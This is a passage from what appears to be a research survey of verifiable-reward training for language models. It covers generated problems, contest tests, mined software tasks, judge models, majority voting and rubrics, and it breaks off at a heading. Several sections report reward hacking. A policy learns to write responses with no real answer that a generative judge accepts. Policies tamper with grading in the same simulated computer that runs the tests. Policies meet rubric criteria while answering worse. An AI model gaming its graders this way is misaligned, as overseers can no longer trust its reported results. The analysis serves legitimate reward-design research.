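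Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, identify the underlying flaw. If the setter, the model that writes problems, earns reward when the solver fails, then a broken problem looks like a very hard one. Their setter must supply an answer with each problem, and a separate verifier examines the pair. The setter earns

R = V × (1 − s)

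where V is 1 if the verifier accepts the pair and 0 otherwise, and s is again the solver's success rate. A broken problem now earns nothing however badly the solver does.

The first trial used integrals, where algebra software can check the setter's answer by differentiating it. In one example, the setter received the function x − arctan x, divided it by 1 + x², and differentiated the result to produce the problem of integrating (2x arctan x − x²)/(1 + x²)². Over 200 training steps, the share of valid problems rose from 30.6% to 75.5%. The valid problems got harder only after validity had improved, with the solver's success rate on them falling from 42.0% to 17.6%.

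No such check exists for general mathematics, so a language model judged each problem and its answer. The table gives the share of test problems that the trained solver, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, got right on a single attempt.

| Training | Competition integrals | General mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 38.8 | 67.6 |
| R-Zero, best round | 31.9 | 66.2 |
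| Setter with verifier | 51.0 | 69.0 |

The exact check made a large difference for integrals. R-Zero barely improved on the untrained model and got slightly worse after the first round. With the language model as judge, the lead over ordinary GRPO was only 1.4 points. The comparison with R-Zero is a little unfair, because R-Zero starts with no problems, while Lai and colleagues gave their setter existing problems to build on. Their judges, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4, are also far stronger than the model in training. The gains shrank quickly, with the three rounds adding 20.0, 2.9 and 0.8 points across all the integral tests.

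A validity check doesn't guarantee that a problem is new or harder. One of the team's showcase examples starts from a triangle problem with two equations about the tangents of the triangle's angles. The setter added a third condition, that the sides a and b are in the ratio 13 to 15. This ratio already follows from the two equations, and the law of tangents turns it directly into the answer, −1/14, so the setter had only added a hint to the old problem. The new version still counted as a challenge because the solver failed it on every sampled attempt.

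### How close the tasks are to real work

Few people need a language model to sort numbers or count permutations by hand, and Zeng and colleagues describe their environments as teaching tools that aren't meant to resemble real tasks. They compare the training to having a pupil multiply by hand when a calculator would be quicker. Gains on programming and mathematics tests give this approach some support, but those tests also have short, checkable answers, so they can't show whether the same practice helps with a vague request or a long software project.

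Other teams generate environments that look more like office work. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a policy uses software tools connected to a database, and the verifier can compare the database before and after the task. When code alone checked the results, small faults in the environment led it to reject correct work. A language model given only the record of the policy's actions did worst. The best results came from giving a language model the database changes as evidence.

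That judge is fairly consistent. When GPT-5.1 marked 100 attempts five times each, pairs of its verdicts agreed 95.5% of the time, although a judge can make the same mistake five times. The need for a judge shows that realistic tasks are harder to verify. A Sudoku verifier needs only the rules, but when the task is to rebook a flight or update a customer's record, someone or something has to decide whether the change in the database is what the customer asked for.

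## Adding checks to data, problems and code that already exist

For many tasks, people have already decided what counts as correct. Volunteers have recorded facts in databases, contest sites have accepted some programs and rejected others, and software developers have written tests for their own code. Several teams build training environments from these records. This saves much of the work of writing new answers and tests, as long as the earlier decisions are sound and a program can apply them.

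### From a database of facts to a training problem

Yu and colleagues offer their method, the Structured In-context Environment, as the alternative to mathematics, code and games. It uses Freebase, a collaboratively built knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of two things and the relation between them, such as (Angelina Jolie, directed, *Unbroken*). Their version of Freebase has 8.3 million triples about 2.56 million things.

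One of their questions asks which film directed by Angelina Jolie is 126 minutes long. The stored answer is *In the Land of Blood and Honey*. A program turns this pair into an environment in four steps:

1. It collects the triples around Jolie and around the answer. Searching from both ends keeps the collection small, because three steps outward from a single entry can reach hundreds of thousands of triples.
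2. It finds the shortest chains of triples that connect Jolie to the film. These are the supporting facts.
3. It ranks the remaining triples, nearly 10,000 on average, by how closely their wording matches the question, and keeps the top ones as distractors. Here they include other films that Jolie directed.
4. It shuffles the supporting facts and distractors together and puts them in the prompt with the question.

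The policy receives a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the stored one and 0 otherwise, plus a bonus for using the required format. The training questions came from two existing datasets, WebQSP and CWQ, and a third, GrailQA, was used only for testing. The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly, with DeepSeek-R1 for comparison.

| Model and prompt | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
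|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, all facts | 26.3 | 34.4 | 40.5 |
| Trained, all facts | 93.4 | 87.7 | 85.8 |
| Trained, half of the supporting facts | 86.4 | 78.2 | 81.7 |
| Trained, distractors only | 72.8 | 56.1 | 71.5 |
| Trained, no triples at all | 59.7 | 36.7 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all facts | 86.3 | 76.2 | 86.8 |

Yu and colleagues emphasise the 34-to-65-point gap between training with all the facts and training with none. But the model trained with the facts also had them during the test, so the gap mostly reflects being able to look them up. The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is more informative because both models had the same facts. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model beat the far larger DeepSeek-R1 on two of the three sets and nearly matched it on the third, so it clearly learned to find answers in a list of triples.

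When only distractors remain, the model has to eliminate wrong answers or remember the right one. Yu and colleagues think this moves it from looking up facts to deeper reasoning, but their printed example fits a simpler explanation, which is that the model remembered the answer. Before training, it chose *By the Sea* and wrongly stated that the triples gave the film's length as 126 minutes. After training, it noticed that the triples contained no running times and recalled the right film from memory. This is better behaviour, but a lucky guess would have earned the same reward.

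The trained model's output also mentions a triple linking the right film to Jolie, although this version should contain no such link. Either the model invented the triple, or the program removed the link in only one direction.

### What the gain in school mathematics measures

The most striking result is on GSM8K, where the same model rose from 29.2% to 87.4% after training on questions about films, people and places. But the starting score is far below what the model can do. Alibaba's technical report for the Qwen2.5 models gives it 91.6% before any such training, which is higher than the final score here, and the RESYN experiments measured it at 82.3%.

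So the gain shows that training removed some obstacle in this test set-up, not that the model became better at mathematics. Yu and colleagues noticed a similar problem with another model, Qwen3-8B. They attribute its low starting score on MATH-500 to overlong answers and failures to follow the format.

They did test whether format explains the gains. When they rewarded the model only for using the right format, its GSM8K score rose to 37.0%, and when they combined this reward with a random one, the score fell to 12.6%. Learning to use the answer tags therefore doesn't fully explain the gains, and neither does the effect that lets some Qwen models gain from random rewards.

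But an exact-match reward, unlike a format reward, also trains the model to put only the bare answer inside the answer tags. A model that writes "She earns $18 a day" there satisfies the format but fails the exact match. This could explain why rewarding correct answers about films restored the score in arithmetic, though it is only a guess, since the paper doesn't print the rejected answers.

Another of their experiments gives a better estimate of how much the graph contributes. When the policy trained on the same questions and answers without any triples, it reached 84.6% on GSM8K, so the graph added 2.8 points. Yu and colleagues ran this comparison with four models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and two sets of logic puzzles. Training with the graph did better in 14 of the 16 cases, by 2.4 points on average, which suggests a real but small benefit.

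The supporting facts seem to matter even less for transfer. With distractors only, the GSM8K score was 87.1%, almost the same as with all the facts. On the harder logic puzzles, removing the supporting facts lowered one model's score from 29.0% to 23.0% but raised another's from 73.5% to 80.0%. If the policy were learning to reason in steps from chains of linked facts, removing them should have lowered scores more consistently.

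The evidence for scalability is also weaker than the paper suggests. The program generates only the context automatically. For every environment it also needs a question, its answer, and a list of the things named in each, all of which came from the existing datasets. Adding a million facts to Freebase would give the program more distractors but no new questions. A program could remove this limit by choosing a chain of facts and having a language model phrase it as a question, but Yu and colleagues did not try this. Their control without triples, an ordinary set of questions with an answer key, produced most of the gain in mathematics.

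### Writing tests for contest problems

Programming contests supply hard problems that people have already solved, but most contest sites keep their tests private. The tests that public training sets use instead are often poor. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in the APPS collection are wrong.

Their method has GPT-4o write small programs that produce the tests. The model reads the problem and one correct solution, and then writes four things:

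- **A validator**, which checks that an input obeys the rules in the problem statement.
- **About ten small inputs**, modelled on the examples in the statement.
- **Random generators**, with a separate one for each kind of output where necessary. If nearly every random input has the answer "no", a program that always prints "no" would pass.
- **Targeted generators**, which aim at mistakes that programmers are likely to make.

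One example in the model's instructions asks whether a whole number from 1 to 100 is the sum of two positive even numbers. A careless program outputs yes for every even number, which is wrong only for 2. Twenty random inputs would miss that case 82% of the time, so the targeted generator returns 2. Other generators catch programs that are correct but too slow. A method that adds up path lengths in a tree may be fast on random trees but thousands of times slower on a large tree that is a single chain.

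As in EvalPlus, trusted solutions supply the expected outputs. The pipeline runs up to eight human-written solutions and requires two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. For the 25.4% of problems where several outputs can be correct, the model also writes a program to compare outputs. Fees averaged 23 cents per problem.

He, Choi and colleagues started with 47,100 problems and dropped those without a known solution or with unusual input and output, leaving 32,500. The pipeline produced tests for 26,600 of these. It failed most often because all the supposedly correct solutions were wrong, which happened in 6.6% of cases. In another 5.9% the solutions disagreed too much, and in 3.7% the model produced no valid input.

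### How much better the new tests are

The headline gains of 11.23 percentage points in precision and 11.03 in recall are averages over comparisons with two older test collections, TACO and CodeContests, on programs written by three language models and by people.

| Author of the programs | Problems | TACO | CodeContests | HardTestGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | All levels | 61.0 | 51.6 | 79.2 |
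| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Hardest | 17.8 | 10.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | All levels | 87.8 | 84.7 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4o | Hardest | 63.3 | 57.7 | 82.4 |
| People | All levels | 81.5 | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| People | Hardest | 62.2 | 56.8 | 64.2 |

The improvement was large for programs written by language models, which matter most in training. For programs written by people, the new tests were slightly less precise overall than TACO's. He, Choi and colleagues explain that weaker programmers more often write correct but slow programs, which the new tests are good at catching.

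On the hardest problems, 44% of the 7-billion-parameter model's accepted programs were still wrong, partly because the model rarely solves such problems. If only 1% of programs are correct, a test suite that accepts 1% of the wrong ones will accept about as many wrong programs as right ones. A policy that is starting to learn hard problems also solves few of them, so it needs much better tests than one that solves most of them.

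The effect on training was modest. He, Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems with each set of tests and evaluated it on 105 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The untrained model solved 38.5% on a single attempt. Training with TACO's tests lowered this to 37.0%, and training with the new tests raised it to 39.4%, a gain of about one problem. The gain was larger with ten attempts per problem, where the score rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO's tests and to 64.8% with the new ones.

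### Tests that break the rules

A bad test can also reject correct programs. Suppose a problem asks for an order in which to do tasks when some must come before others. If the test input says that A must precede B and B must precede A, no order exists, and a correct program may crash or print nonsense. CodeContests made many of its tests by randomly changing existing inputs, which easily produces contradictions like this.

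In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had one language-model agent write input generators for these problems and another write validators. Only 67.1% of the original 1.18 million tests passed the validators. The researchers also ran the original and new tests on 1.72 million submissions with known official verdicts. On more than 4,000 of about 10,000 problems, the original tests rejected at least 90% of correct programs. The new tests nearly doubled the number of problems on which at least 90% of correct programs passed and at least 90% of wrong ones failed.

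Yet replacing the tests improved a 32-billion-parameter model only slightly. Compared with training on the original tests, training on the new ones raised its LiveCodeBench score by 0.7 points on easy problems, 2.6 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. A likely reason is that the training method, taken from *DAPO*, discards groups in which every rollout fails. A problem whose tests reject nearly all correct programs therefore wastes computation but seldom causes a bad update to the policy.

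### Tests built from faulty programs

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RobustTests, a system that collects faulty programs and uses them to write tests. A language model writes many flawed programs for each problem, and the system keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all. The model is then given several of these programs and writes inputs on which at least one should fail. A reference solution supplies the correct outputs. The system groups tests that catch the same faulty programs and picks a few from each group, so the suite covers many kinds of mistake without growing too long.

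Qwen3-32B was trained with tests from several methods, and each method supplied about 40 tests per problem. The model scored 68.4% on LiveCodeBench after training with RobustTests and 65.4% after training with the tests from CodeContests+. About half a point of the difference came from a change in the reward, which gave programs up to 0.1 for passing some of the tests.

In the same comparison, HardTestGen's method scored 65.3%, no better than the 65.8% for having a model write tests directly. This is surprising because He, Choi and colleagues found that directly written tests accept far more wrong programs than HardTestGen's do. Zhang, Yan and colleagues used their own reimplementation of the method, and limiting it to 40 tests may have removed some of its advantage. Still, the result suggests that a more precise test suite doesn't always produce a better policy.

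RobustTests also gives a rare estimate of how many model-written tests are invalid. The validators rejected about 30% of the generated tests, and human inspection found that about 10% of the rest were still invalid. If those errors were spread evenly and each one made correct programs fail, only 1.5% of 40-test suites would be free of them (0.9⁴⁰), and the policy would hardly ever earn a full reward. Since training worked, the invalid tests must either be concentrated in certain problems or often do no harm, because a correct program may well give the same output as the reference solution even on an input that breaks the problem's rules.

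All three projects depend on solutions that people have written. Wang and colleagues estimate that more than 100,000 problems have public statements and correct solutions, so the method could be extended to more problems. It doesn't help with a new problem that nobody has solved.

### Mining the history of software projects

SWE-bench took its tasks from fixes in 12 Python projects, but other software projects offer many more. The same approach works for any pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

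*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such cases in 20 programming languages. The table shows how many pull requests remained after each stage.

| Stage | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| All collected | 29,511,758 |
| Include tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also linked to a problem report | 805,598 |
| From suitable projects | 583,809 |
| Project runs, and a test changes from fail to pass | 41,349 |
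| Problem report is clear enough | 32,079 |

Only about one pull request in 920 became a task. Many of the losses in the later stages came from failed installations. Before any test can run, an agent has to install the project and the software it depends on, and a single attempt succeeded for only about 20% of projects. In a trial on 103 projects, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the success rate from 27% to 63%.

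In the final stage, three language models judge whether each report is clear enough, and all three must approve it. Badertdinov and colleagues tested the judges' instructions on the tasks that human reviewers had labelled for SWE-bench Verified. When a single judge flagged a report as unclear, it was right 83% of the time, but it caught only 10% of the unclear reports. Three judges should catch more, though probably still fewer than half.

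They also release over 120,000 tasks built from pull requests with no linked report, and a language model writes the problem descriptions for these tasks. They did not train a model on either collection, so the value of both for training is still unknown.

R2E-Gym likewise starts from real code changes and has a model write the descriptions. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes Scale-SWE, a collection for which an agent also writes a test when the developers left no suitable one. The test must fail on the old code and pass on the new, but it may still reject other good fixes or accept bad ones.

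### Breaking code that works

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) avoid most of the installation work by setting up a project before creating tasks from it. They install the project once, confirm that most of its tests pass, and then damage the code. A damaged version becomes a task if at least one test that used to pass now fails. The policy has to repair the code, and the project's own tests check the result.

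Methods of adding bugs to working code differed in how often they broke a test. Asking a language model to insert a bug broke a test 56.0% of the time. Random edits, such as deleting a loop or changing an operator, did so 40.2% of the time, and undoing an old pull request did so 33.8% of the time. Having a model rewrite a function from its description alone broke a test in 35.0% of cases, even though the model was trying to write correct code. Combining bugs that had already broken tests did so 96.9% of the time.

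The result was 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects, for $1,360 in fees and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. The fees come to less than three cents per task, while AI companies reportedly pay suppliers $200 to $2,000 per task. The tasks are not equivalent, since the typical bug in this set changes only five lines, but the comparison shows how much cheaper a software task can be when the code and tests already exist.

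The training evidence is encouraging but indirect. Yang, Lieret and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the tasks, kept 5,016 attempts that passed the tests, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 33.4 points to 40.2%. They used the tests only to choose which attempts to imitate, so much of the gain may come from copying a stronger model.

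In a smaller experiment, models trained on repairs of deliberately inserted bugs scored 5.7%, compared with 8.6% to 9.2% for models trained on the other three types of bug. The bugs that were easiest to request were therefore the least useful, although each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 to 2 points.

### What validation removed from 365,000 tasks

In July 2026, Prime Intellect released 23 of these collections in a common format, with about 198,000 software tasks, 28,600 command-line tasks and 137,600 web-research tasks. The company's *Scaling Agentic RL* describes two checks on the software tasks. The tests must pass with the developers' fix in place and fail when the code is unchanged. The company repeated failed runs up to ten times to separate broken tasks from ones that fail only occasionally.

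| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 15% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 53% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80% |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the company dropped whole programming languages from SWE-rebench V2 when their installations were broken. Still, the rates show that tasks that worked for their creators often fail elsewhere. Some tests need a network connection or depend on timing, and some tasks counted as solved before anyone changed any code.

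The headline figure of 365,000 includes tasks whether or not they have been validated. All 32,079 tasks from SWE-rebench V2 are included, for example, and some collections have not yet gone through the checks. Many of the web-research tasks are also graded by a language model instead of an exact check.

Prime Intellect acknowledges two faults that its checks can't find. The first is overly strict tests, a problem also seen in SWE-bench Verified. The checks miss these because the original fix passes them by definition. The second is that a policy can tamper with the grading, because it works inside the same simulated computer that later runs the tests. The company has seen this in its own training runs. R2E-Gym originally left its tests where the policy could read them, and Prime Intellect now hides them until scoring. It plans to move grading to a separate machine, which would prevent tampering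 but would not fix overly strict tests.

### Choosing between the three sources

| | Knowledge graph | Contest problems | Software projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people had already supplied | Facts, questions and answers | Problems and correct solutions | Working code, tests and often a fix |
| Human work for more tasks | New questions with labelled answers | Almost none where solutions exist | About eight minutes per project in SWE-smith, none in SWE-rebench V2 |
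| Main weakness of the check | Rejects other names for the right answer | Accepts wrong programs on hard problems | Demands details that the task never mentions |
| Skills practised | Finding and combining facts | Designing algorithms | Finding and fixing faults in large programs |

Software projects supply the most tasks and cover the widest range of skills, but their checks vary the most in quality. SWE-rebench V2 covers only projects that run in a single container, which excludes many systems that depend on several services or an outside database. Contest problems have more reliable checks and the best-controlled training experiments, although those experiments tested only contest programming. The knowledge graph has the simplest check, but nobody has measured how often that check is wrong, and the graph's benefit over plain questions and answers was about two points.

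These methods get more checkable tasks out of expert work, but they don't replace it. This matters most for difficult tasks, because a contest problem is excluded if nobody has solved it, and a graph question needs a known answer. Damaging working code is a partial exception, because undoing the damage always restores a working program. A repair can therefore be checked however hard the fault is to find.

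## Trials of rewards without an exact check

Rule-based checkers reject many correct answers outside mathematics, even when experts have supplied reference answers. Researchers have tried replacing the exact check with a vote among the policy's own answers, a list of marking criteria, the probability that the policy gives to the reference answer, or a language model that compares each answer with the reference.

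### A language model as judge

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in its exam data had a single numerical answer that simple rules could check. The share was 45.4% for college questions across many subjects. The paper instead uses a judge model with 7 billion parameters, which reads the question, the last line of the policy's response and the reference answer, then outputs yes or no. The reward can be the verdict or the judge's confidence, so a judge that is 70% sure of a "yes" gives 0.7.

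The team collected 160,000 responses from a policy in training, had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model mark them, and trained the small judge model to reproduce those marks. Nobody labelled the responses by hand, but experts had written all the college questions and answers for multiple-choice exams. The team removed the wrong options from these questions.

The table gives the percentage of test questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly after training on 30,000 questions of each type.

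| Training | School mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Imitation of the reference answers | 45.7 | 23.1 |
| Reward from a text-matching rule | 57.2 | 24.2 |
| Reward from the 72B judge | 62.3 | 30.3 |
| Reward from the 7B judge | 62.2 | 31.2 |

Training with the 7B judge produced scores 7.0 points higher on college subjects than training with the rule, and about 4 points higher with each of two other training algorithms. The rule is a weak baseline because it accepts a response only if the response contains the reference text. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the college score fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule and rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the judge. The score may have fallen because the policy learned to satisfy the text-matching rule without committing to one answer, but the team did not test this explanation.

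In the conference version, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) emphasise that their 7B policy beat the 72B Qwen model by 8.6 points. But the larger model had not been trained on these exams, and training a model to imitate the reference answers was enough to beat its score of 22.6%. The 72B model also marked the final test, so the policy's score could be inflated if it had learned to exploit mistakes that the 7B judge inherited from the 72B model. The 72B model's marks agreed closely with GPT-4o's, which makes a large distortion less likely.

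### How often judges are wrong

In one setting, the best judge that Li and colleagues tested agreed with expert marks on 96.5% of answers in chemistry, 91.8% in physics and 89.2% in biology. Its overall accuracy was 89.1%, which implies only about 79% in mathematics, since the four subjects had roughly equal numbers of questions. Judges trained for marking tended to reject correct answers written in a different form, while general models accepted more wrong answers. Testing a judge also takes expert work. For Li and colleagues' benchmark, specialists chose about 4,000 questions, and two annotators and a reviewer marked each response.

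Judges can be much worse than rules where rules work well. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. J was therefore about 0.5 for the model and 0.9 for the rules. They also cite a study by Yan and colleagues, in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

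### A judge that failed during training

As in the *TinyV* experiments, Huang and colleagues had a judge re-examine only the answers that the rules rejected. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as judge, the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer.

The team then fine-tuned the same model to mark answers. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. Yet the best policy trained with it scored only 55.6%. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks for the same policy fell. The policy had learned to write responses with no real answer, which the fine-tuned model accepted.

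The fine-tuned judge was generative, meaning it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A discriminative judge, which gives its verdict directly, remained reliable in the same kind of training, and the gap between its rewards and GPT-4o's stayed below 0.004. Huang and colleagues suggest that text in a response can steer a generative judge's reasoning, and that a judge giving a direct verdict has less reasoning to steer. However, the discriminative judge was also twice as large and had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the reasoning.

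Su and colleagues call their judge generative, but it outputs only yes or no, so it is closer to the kind that proved robust. This may be why their scores kept rising, but training against a yes-or-no judge can still fail. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Li, Wu and Liu in which five of ten training runs against such a judge collapsed. The ordinary DeepSeek judge was also easy to fool in direct tests, although the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the loopholes.

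### Majority votes

Voting removes the need for reference answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of vote as R-Zero, but on existing questions, treating the most common of 64 answers to each question as correct.

On the 2024 AIME, only 37% of these keys were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong key still gives most wrong answers the correct reward of 0. Suppose that 6 of the 64 rollouts agree on a wrong answer, 2 give the correct one, and the other 56 are scattered over different wrong answers. The vote picks the answer shared by the 6 rollouts as the key. Those 6 and the 2 correct rollouts get the wrong reward, but the other 56 correctly get 0, so 87.5% of the rewards are right. If every problem with a wrong key looked like this, the overall share of correct rewards would be 37% + 63% × 87.5%, or 92%.

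The untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its answers on average, so its mistakes were widely scattered, which is consistent with this explanation.

But a high share of correct marks doesn't mean the update is helpful. If all 64 rollouts in the example entered a GRPO update, each of the 6 with the winning wrong answer would get an advantage of +3.11, and the other 58, including the 2 correct ones, would each get −0.32. The policy would move towards the wrong answer on that problem even though seven in eight marks were right. Any improvement has to come from problems with correct keys, or from general habits such as finishing an answer in the right form.

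### Gains on small sets

Training on the AIME's 30 questions without their answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on those questions from 12.9% to 40.2%. Some of this gain is suspect because the same model improves on MATH-500 even with random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, while Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero. The most persuasive result is that a Llama model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved from 51.7% to 69.2%.

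The method worked less well on harder problems, where the policy's answers are less likely to agree on the right one. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its score rose by 45.4 points on the easiest problems and 16.8 on the hardest.

Correct answer keys may not be necessary for some of the gain. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) picked 32 problems on which a small Qwen model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the keys was correct, yet the model's scores on two outside competitions had risen. The result resembles the gains some Qwen models make with random rewards.

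### Collapse on large sets

The same study shows why votes cannot replace answer keys in a long training run. Each update makes the winning answer more likely, which makes it more likely to win again. Let p be the probability of that answer and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current policy. If training fully optimised the reward at each round, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

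With β = 1, an answer's probability would rise from 30% to 54%, 76% and then 90%. Real updates are smaller, but they also raise the probability whether the answer is right or wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that if the winning answer never changes and its probability keeps rising, the policy ends up giving that answer every time.

Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of the *DAPO* problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while the number of correct answers fell. Tuning the settings only postponed the decline, and the policy still collapsed after about 1,000 steps in the most stable configuration. Rewards for the policy's own confidence also failed, and some led it to write very short answers or repeat itself.

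The researchers suspect that a small set is safe because the policy can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 32 problems had drifted about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512.

Taking more samples fixes only some of the wrong labels that majority voting produces. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes votes that go wrong by chance, because the sample is small, from votes that go wrong because the policy's most likely answer is wrong. In the second case, more samples make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

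Average scores can hide the problems a policy loses during training on votes. Gupta and Joshi report a result from *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which followed individual problems during such training. Across three models, the policies lost 21.6% of the problems and learned only 0.7% new ones, while their average success on a single attempt stayed level or rose. This can happen when a policy becomes more consistent on problems it usually solves but loses its occasional successes on the others.

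Voting doesn't require an expert to write answers, but someone still needs a separate set of problems with known answers to tell when to stop training.

### A Lean check on the winning answer

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the vote but adds an outside check. Software translates the problem and the winning answer into Lean and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, rollouts with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Checking only the winning answer takes one verification per group of rollouts, instead of one for every different answer.

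If no proof is found, the answer may be wrong, or the translation or proof search may have failed. Rewarding the winning answer would bring back the original problem, and giving every rollout 0 would teach the policy nothing. The method instead lowers the winning answer's reward and divides the rest among the other answers according to how many rollouts gave each one. This keeps the policy exploring but gives it no evidence about which answer is right, because the other answers have no proof either.

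The team trained three models on mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that one of them averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks when trained with the Lean check and 35.56 when trained with true answer keys. The other two models also scored about the same either way. On this evidence, an automatic proof check can be nearly as useful for training as an answer key, at least on problems that the software can formalize.

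The check is less reliable than Lean itself, because a badly translated statement can still be proved in Lean. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for the whole process, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong. The process also does not work in subjects where nobody has formalized the basic concepts.

Even a much less accurate check can improve a vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers that pass a tool's check get more weight. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed were correct, yet the weighted vote beat the plain one in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer that failed the check made results worse, presumably because such an unreliable tool also rejects many correct answers.

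### Rubrics

Some questions have no single correct answer to check against. A rubric lists criteria for a good response, and a judge decides whether the response meets each one. For a question about sudden chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for listing other warning signs and 2 for not making a firm diagnosis. A response that does everything except list the warning signs would earn 7 of the 10 points, or a reward of 0.7.

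A reward from a judge that scores responses against a rubric can fail in two ways that need different remedies. The judge may give credit for emergency advice when the response only mentions a hospital, which a better judge would fix. The rubric itself needs fixing if it omits a dangerous drug interaction, because a harmful response could then earn full marks even from a perfect judge.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Mahmoud and colleagues that found both problems. With a panel of leading models as the reference, a weak judge credited 10.3% of the medical criteria that responses did not meet and missed 6.8% of those they did. In science, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. The errors grew during training, with mistaken credits rising from 39% to 65% of the medical criteria for which the policy newly earned credit.

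A stronger judge showed no such trend. But when other judges compared whole responses without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts. The policy apparently answered the questions less well after training, even though it had become better at meeting the criteria.

*Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, provides the most useful test of how rubrics are written. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies trained with rubrics whose writers had reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them. A reference answer probably helps by showing the writer which facts matter in a particular case. HealthBench also marks responses with rubrics, so the scores may partly reflect practice at being marked this way, but that would apply to both policies.

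An incomplete rubric is less harmful than a wrong one. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, leaving out criteria lowered scores gradually, while reversing their meaning cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9. Experts therefore do more good by getting the main criteria right than by listing every one. Writing a rubric still requires knowing what a good answer contains, as writing an answer key does.

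### The probability of the reference answer

VeriFree and RLPR use a reference answer but no judge. The policy writes its reasoning, then a program inserts the reference answer after it and computes the probability the policy assigns to that answer. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable receives a higher reward.

When only one wording is correct, VeriFree gives the same average reward as an exact check, but with less noise. If the policy would write the correct answer 60% of the time after a given line of reasoning, an exact check would give a reward of 1 in 60% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree would give 0.6 every time.

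When an answer has several correct wordings, as most do outside mathematics, the method's reward is too low. If the reference is "sodium chloride" and the policy would write "NaCl" 70% of the time and "sodium chloride" 20% of the time, it is right in 90% of attempts but its reward is only 0.2. Training wastes effort on style by pushing the policy towards the reference wording. The VeriFree paper includes a test of adding equivalent answers, but Gupta and Joshi report that this helped only slightly.

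Long answers add a further difficulty, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give a product of 0.12. RLPR instead uses the average token probability, which is 0.9 in this case. But one crucial word hardly affects an average. If the policy's reasoning points to "increases" where the reference has "decreases", that token might have a probability of 0.01, but the average over twenty tokens would fall only to 0.86.

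RLPR's score separated right answers from wrong ones well. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison with human marks on general questions, using a measure where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. RLPR scored about 0.90, a model-based verifier 0.69 and a rule-based one 0.61. These figures measure how well each method ranks finished responses, not how much a policy improves when trained on its scores. Published training results are hard to compare because different graders give the same method different scores.

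### Labels for a fifth of the problems

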